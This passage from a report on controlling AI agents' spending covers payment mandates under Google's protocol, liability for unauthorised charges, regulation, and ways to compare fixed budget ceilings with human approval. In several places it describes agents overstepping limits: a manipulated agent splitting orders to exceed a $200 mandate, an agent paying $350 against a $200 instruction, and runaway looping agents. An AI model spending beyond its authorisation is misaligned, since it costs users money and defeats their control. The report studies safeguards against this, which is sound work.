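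4. If everything matches, the payment goes through, and the shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The protocol recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. An old mandate is a risk because a user who asked for sneakers may no longer want them, or may have bought them elsewhere.

If the price is $215, the credential provider has to reject the payment. The agent can ask for a higher maximum, but raising it takes a new signature from the user. The shop or the credential provider can also return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact purchase. The approval screen has to run on ordinary code without a language model, because AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker.

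In one variant, the company that provides the agent signs on the user's behalf. The separation then depends on the company keeping its signing key away from the agent, which an auditor would need to check.

The protocol is weaker when an agent buys more than once. It forbids the agent to use the same open mandate for a second purchase unless it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. It allows payment companies to reject overlapping purchases but doesn't require them to. If none does, a manipulated agent could place two $199 orders at the same moment under a $200 mandate, much as the sub-agents in Khan's test all spent from one unlocked budget.

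The user can add a budget that caps the total for planned repeat purchases. The documentation gives the maximum for a single payment in cents, but it doesn't specify the unit for the budget, and its sample value is "1000.00". A developer who enters 100,000, meaning cents, might authorise $100,000 instead of $1,000. Testing with a very small budget first would be wise.

Dakota warns that people most often authorise more than they intended by confusing a limit shared by several payees with a limit for each payee. With three payees, a monthly limit of 10,000 allows 10,000 in total if it is shared, or 30,000 if it applies to each payee.

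The card networks are building related systems. Mastercard has worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised an agent to do. The two companies have contributed Verifiable Intent and Google's protocol to the FIDO Alliance, which sets industry standards for secure sign-in. The alliance's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, says Google's protocol defines how users give permission, while Verifiable Intent lets banks, card networks and shops check that permission without relying on one company's private logs.

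### Who bears an unauthorised charge

Suppose a user in the United States gives an agent her debit card details and tells it to spend no more than $200, but it pays $350. She may have to bear the whole $350, though she would probably consider at least $150 of it unauthorised. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains that under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, the payment is presumed authorised if the consumer gave an agent her credentials to make payments, even if the agent did something she never intended.

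Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, treats a payment as authorised if the person who started it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably includes payments by an agent that exceeded its instructions, though the law gives consumers a separate right to dispute some purchases.

A bank can't use its contract to make a consumer liable for more than Regulation E allows on an unauthorised transfer, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* points out. This protection doesn't apply if the law counts the transfer as authorised. According to Chargeflow, a company that sells services for handling payment disputes, Regulation E doesn't specify whether an AI agent counts as a person with authority to transfer money. Chargeflow found no guidance on this from the Consumer Financial Protection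 Bureau.

American Express has promised more than these rules seem to require. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company had announced protection against mistaken purchases by registered AI agents. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the customer must have authorised a registered agent, and the agent must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent. American Express says on its page that it will protect eligible customers "in the future", but one of its executives told This Week in Fintech that the protection had already launched, so anyone relying on it should first check whether it is in effect.

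Google's protocol supplies the signed mandates and receipts as evidence but leaves it to others to decide who pays. For the user in the example, the main benefit of a $200 mandate is that the credential provider should refuse the $350 payment. If the payment goes through anyway, she has signed proof of the lower limit. An instruction typed into a chat with the agent doesn't block a payment and is weaker evidence.

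All of this mainly concerns consumers. A business that gives an agent a company card depends much more on its contracts with the bank and the agent's provider, and should read them before raising the card's limit.

### What laws and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act sets relevant duties only for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. These duties were delayed and now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. Those organisations must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must be able to override the system's output and stop it, and the system's design must help them stay aware of automation bias.

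The Act's articles on logging and human oversight don't mention limits on steps, spending or time, and they don't require a person to approve each increase. An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so its operator may have no duty under these articles to record increases. Logging them would still be sensible for a high-risk system, because if a raised limit lets a hiring agent reject another 500 applicants, an investigator will want to know who raised it.

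Singapore announced a governance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026 (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and the agency that wrote it issued an updated version in May (Digital Policy Alert, *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the framework's four areas: assessing and bounding risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to act responsibly.

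None of those four headings mentions budgets, but a spending ceiling is an obvious way to bound a risk in advance, and an approver with real authority fits the requirement of *meaningful* accountability. Although the framework is voluntary, Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents supplied by someone else.

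American regulators have said less. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that it wasn't the time for new laws on AI agents, Chargeflow reports. He also warned companies against using agents to avoid blame and said that audit trails show what really happened. His remarks, made at an event, don't create any duty.

The general law of agency governs when one person can bind another, but it has no rules about token or step budgets. A human agent has actual authority to do something if, based on what the principal has said or done, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it done. An AI agent probably isn't an agent in this sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it.

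The law of agency therefore applies most clearly to the people around the agent. If a deputy who may raise limits to $8 raises one to $20, the deputy has no actual authority for the last $12. The company will probably still have to pay the model provider, which could not have known about the internal rule, but the company can hold the deputy to account.

The company can also approve such an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Suppose an employee may order up to $5,000 of stock and uses an agent to order $6,000. If the company learns of this and sells the goods as usual, it has probably ratified the order and can't later disown it. But ratification generally requires knowing the important facts, so a manager who signs off a monthly AI bill without seeing the individual increases hasn't clearly ratified any of them.

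## Comparing the schemes on the same set of runs

Whoever is responsible for a rule that will grant thousands of limit increases should test it before relying on it. The cheapest way to do this is to use runs that have already finished.

### Replaying finished runs

To replay a run, the operator needs its cost after each step and its final result. The operator then works out, for each scheme, where the run would have stopped, what it would have spent by then and whether it would have finished the task. Lin and colleagues tested their "impossible" rule this way. Because the operator applies every scheme to the same runs, none can look better just because it got easier tasks.

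Replay also shows which stops were mistakes, whereas once a harness stops a live run, nobody can tell whether it would have finished. For this reason, *Divergent Paths* (2026), which covers stopping agents' practice runs early during training, used replay to choose its settings.

The operator should choose the limits on one batch of runs and test them on another, because limits tuned to particular runs will look better on those runs than on new ones. Shrivastava (2026) did this in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, using a loop in which one model drafts an answer and another criticises it. On 60 test questions, a rule that stopped when the drafts no longer changed in meaning used 38% fewer tokens than a fixed cap of six rounds. A version that also had a model judge every draft stopped even sooner, but the judging brought its total to 129% more tokens than the six-round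 cap. A fixed cap of three rounds used 53% fewer. None of these rules caused a detectable loss of quality, although the quality scores came from a small, noisy model. A comparison should therefore include a few simple fixed limits, because they may perform better than a more complex rule.

It should also charge each scheme for its checks and for the successes it loses. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained a small model to predict from an agent's last three steps whether the run would fail. They show that stopping runs early lowers the cost per solved task only if

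*g* > *m* + *r*,

where *g* is the share of the agents' cost that the stops avoid, *m* is the cost of the checks as a share of the same total, and *r* is the share of successful runs stopped by mistake. They replayed 425 coding runs that had cost $28.44 altogether. Checks by a large model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have cost $33.20. The small model's checks cost 44 cents and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%.

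Cutting runs short saved about $1.55 but lost three solved tasks. If a solved task was worth more than about 52 cents, letting every run finish would have been better. As with the ceilings earlier, net value is a better guide than cost per success.

A rule that works on one set of tasks may fail on another. With the same threshold, the small model wrongly stopped 1.0% of successful runs on the first set and 27.8% on a second, although it distinguished failures from successes about equally well on both. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because longer runs are checked more times, and each check can raise a false alarm.

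### What the logs can't show

Replay can test a lower limit than the runs had, but not a higher one. Suppose the 100 runs had a $4 ceiling, which stopped 15 of them, while the other 85 finished their tasks. If all 15 stopped runs were about to finish, a $10 ceiling would have netted almost $1,825. If none would ever have finished, it would have netted $1,435. The logs can't distinguish between these cases, so they can't show whether the $10 ceiling would have done better than the $4 ceiling, which netted $1,525.

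This gap is easy to miss in a table of results. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) replayed agents' attempts at hacking challenges under a cap of 80 cents. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76% of the challenges under that cap and 86% with its full $2.10. DeepSeek v4 Pro's runs had stopped at 75 cents, so there was nothing above the cap to replay. Its measured gain from the budget above 80 cents was therefore zero, with a 95% interval from zero to zero. That interval makes the result look very precise, and the researchers warn readers about this.

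Reaching a limit isn't evidence that a run was close to finishing. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the hacking challenges it failed, yet a much larger token budget barely raised its success rate.

The operator therefore needs some runs with high limits on everything, including steps and time. McFadyen and colleagues warn that success rates can seem to level off only because a step cap or timeout cut the runs short. Even good logs go out of date when the operator changes models.

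Replay also assumes that the agent would have taken the same steps under a different limit. That is reasonable if the agent can't see its budget, as in Kassianik's tests, but not if it can. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave a web-research agent a limit of ten calls per tool. It answered 10.3% of questions correctly when it couldn't see its remaining budget and 12.8% when it could. Replaying logs from agents that see their budgets therefore gives a rough estimate at best, and the operator should confirm the result with a small live trial.

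Nor do logs record what an approver would have decided, which is another reason to test approvers on old requests.

### Letting some stopped runs continue

Fraud detection has a similar problem, because when a filter blocks a payment, nobody learns whether it was fraudulent. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes a solution from the payments company Stripe. The filter lets through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked, and analysts count each of them as 20. Letting through more of the doubtful cases and fewer of the obvious ones works even better, with each weighted by one divided by its chance of getting through. The company sets a budget for the fraud this lets in.

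An operator can do the same with stopped runs. Out of 1,000 runs like those in the example, 150 would stop at $4. Suppose the harness lets a random one in five of these continue to $10. At the example's rates, 10 of the 30 finish. Each represents five stopped runs, so an estimated 50 of the 150 were false stops. In this example, the finished tasks are worth $200, which is more than the $160 in extra cost.

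If 10 of 30 continued runs finish, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 51%. Raising the limit to $10 for every stopped run pays off if more than 27% would finish, which is within that range, so 30 runs are too few to decide. Deciding would take roughly 230, though when the share is this close to 27%, the wrong choice costs little per run.

The harness should choose at random which runs continue, and do so before anyone looks at them, or people will pick the promising ones. Runs that could do irreversible damage should continue only in an isolated copy of the system. The same method works for requests that an approver has refused, and it is the only direct way to measure the approver's false stops.

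### Results for the 100 runs

This example uses invented figures to show how the comparison works. A review takes five minutes of a person's time, which costs $5 at $60 an hour. When spending on a run reaches $4, the approver decides whether it can continue to $10, and allows this for four of the five slow runs and two of the ten hopeless ones.

With either approval or the mixture, 89 tasks then finish and the agents cost $203. The 85 quicker runs cost $115, the four slow runs that continue cost $32, the two hopeless ones that continue cost $20, and the nine that stop at $4 cost $36. The two schemes differ only in the number of reviews. With approval, the approver reviews 30 requests at $2, grants them all, and reviews 15 more at $4. With the mixture, the harness grants the increase to $4 automatically, so the approver reviews only the last 15.

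| Scheme | Tasks finished | Agent cost | Cost of reviews | Net value | Net value at ten times the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed $10 ceiling | 90 | $255 | $0 | $1,545 | $15,450 |
| Automatic to $4, then one review | 89 | $203 | $75 | $1,502 | $15,695 |
| Approval at $2 and $4 | 89 | $203 | $225 | $1,352 | $15,545 |

The fixed ceiling performs best at the original scale. Under the approval scheme, the 45 reviews cost more than the agents do. Even the mixture does worse than stopping every run at $4, which nets $1,525, because the reviews cost $75 and the approver's choices gain only $52.

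The last column multiplies all agent costs and task values by ten, while a review still costs $5. This completely changes the ranking of the schemes, and the mixture comes first.

To find where the schemes cross, let *s* be the scale. Before reviews, both approval and the mixture earn 1,577*s*, and the fixed ceiling earns 1,545*s*. The mixture is better when

1,577*s* − 75 > 1,545*s*,

which means 32*s* > 75, or *s* above about 2.3. For approval at both limits, the condition is 32*s* > 225, or *s* above about 7. A cheaper review has the same effect as more expensive runs. At the original scale, the mixture would win if a review cost less than $2.13.

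The crossovers also depend on how well the operator chose the ceiling. With hindsight, $8 was the best ceiling for these runs. If the approver's increases also stop at $8, the mixture beats that ceiling only above 4.7 times the original scale, and approval only above 14 times. Part of the benefit of reviews here comes from compensating for a ceiling that is slightly too high.

### How good the approver has to be

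In the example, the approver judges 80% of both the slow and the hopeless runs correctly. If that share is *a*, the gain over the $10 ceiling, before subtracting the cost of reviews, is (140*a* − 80)*s*.

| Runs judged correctly | Gain before reviews, original scale | Mixture wins above | Approval wins above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | $4 | 18.8 times | 56.3 times |
| 70% | $18 | 4.2 times | 12.5 times |
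| 80% | $32 | 2.3 times | 7.0 times |
| 90% | $46 | 1.6 times | 4.9 times |
| 100% | $60 | 1.3 times | 3.8 times |

Below about 57%, the fixed ceiling does better at every scale. At the original scale, it does better even if the approver is perfect, because a perfect approver would bring the mixture to only $1,530. If the approver grants every request, the mixture becomes a $10 ceiling that costs $75 more to run.

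Mistakenly refusing an increase to a slow run loses $16, while extending a hopeless one wastes $6, so an approver who is unsure should lean towards granting the increase. This advice could reverse if the tasks were worth less.

The calculation somewhat understates what approval would net, because it assumes that the approver learns nothing at $2. If the approver could recognise all ten hopeless runs at $2 and made no mistakes at $4, approval would need ten fewer reviews and net $1,450. That is still well below what the fixed ceiling nets, and judging runs perfectly so early is probably impossible.

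### What the calculation leaves out

**Delay** counts most against approval. Among the tasks that finish, approval causes 23 waits and the mixture causes four. At ten times the original scale, approval leads the fixed ceiling by $95, so the lead disappears if each wait costs more than about $4, or 2% of a $200 task.

**Harm from extra actions** weakens the case for the fixed ceiling, which lets 15 runs continue past $4, while the other two schemes let only six. At the original scale, the mixture becomes better than the ceiling if extended runs do more than $4.78 of damage on average. A 1-in-200 chance per run of deleting something worth $1,000 would be enough.

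Rare, very large losses could outweigh everything in the table. If one run in 1,000 lost $2,000, slightly less than the largest loss in *Token Budgets*, these losses would average $200 per 100 runs, more than the difference between the best and worst schemes at the original scale. A sample of 100 runs would probably contain no such loss. All three schemes depend on a ceiling to prevent it, so making sure the ceiling holds matters more than choosing among the schemes.

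The calculation doesn't include blame, but blame can change the approver's decisions. An approver who is criticised for wasted money but never for a stopped task will refuse too many requests, and in this example wrong refusals cost more than wrong approvals.

### The lack of field comparisons

No published study appears to compare a fixed ceiling, human approval and a mixture of the two on an operator's live runs. The closest studies, by Liang and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, test automated stopping rules on replayed runs and include no human approvers.

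One reason may be that a live comparison needs many runs. At the original scale, the mixture and the fixed ceiling differ by only 43 cents a run, while a single run can gain $19 or lose $10. An operator would need more than 6,000 runs under each scheme to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Replaying both schemes on the same runs would take about 250 runs, because the results differ on only 15% of them. A live trial is still useful for finding large problems, such as approvers who take hours to answer.

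### What to measure in live use

An operator can check most of a scheme's performance from ordinary records if the records, like Docker's, distinguish runs that hit a limit from runs that finished. The middle column below shows the values for the mixture in the example, counting the automatic increase at $2 as the first increase.

| Measure | Example | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of requests approved | 6 of 15 | Near 100%, approvers may not be deciding; near zero, a fixed ceiling would do the same job more cheaply |
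| Share of increased runs that finish | 19 of 30 | If low, the progress check or the approver is missing hopeless runs; if very high, the first limit is probably too low |
| Spending after the first increase on runs that fail | $34 | If it grows, increases are too large or stuck runs are getting several |
| Waiting time for an answer | Not modelled | If long, there are too few approvers or requests reach the wrong person |
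| False stops among refused runs | 1 of 9 | If high, approvers are too strict or lack evidence |

The first two measures should be read together. Approving every request is fine if nearly all the runs then finish, although the operator should ask why the runs need to stop for approval at all. If the approver in the example granted every request, the third measure would rise from $34 to $80.

The median waiting time can hide very long waits. If 19 requests get an answer in five minutes and one waits eight hours, the median is still five minutes, so the operator should also look at the longest waits and count the requests that nobody answered. False stops won't appear in the records unless the harness lets a sample of refused runs continue.

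### A drill with an agent made to loop

Real runaway runs may be too rare to show whether the scheme catches them, so the operator should stage one. A simple way is to ask the agent to fix a test that fails whatever the code does, with a tool that always replies "temporarily unavailable, try again". The run should have the usual limits. Approvers should know that some runs are staged, but not which ones.

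Under the earlier rule with a first limit of $4, increases of $1, an automatic bound of $8 and a ceiling of $20, the progress check should detect the repetition, so the run should pause at $4 without an automatic increase. The approver should refuse the request, and the harness should then close the run and record the refusal. Finally, the operator should compare the provider's bill with the harness's total.

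If that works, the operator can make the drill harder:

- The agent words each command differently, so a search for identical calls finds nothing. The run may then reach $8, but it should go no further without a person.
- Several sub-agents loop at once, which tests the shared limit and the bound on the rate of spending.
- A tool hangs for 20 minutes, which tests whether the time limit can interrupt it.
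- The loop starts at night, and nobody answers the request.

The operator should record how long the loop ran before anyone noticed and how much it had cost by then. In a case study in *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating coding agents, one runaway agent used about $15 of tokens before anyone detected it. *SPOQ* estimates that ten or more such agents running in parallel could cost over $100 an hour.

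Passing one drill is only weak evidence that the scheme catches such loops. Even after ten passes in a row, it could plausibly still miss a quarter of them. Each drill costs at most $20 if the ceiling holds, so the operator can afford to repeat the drills whenever the model, the harness or the progress check changes.
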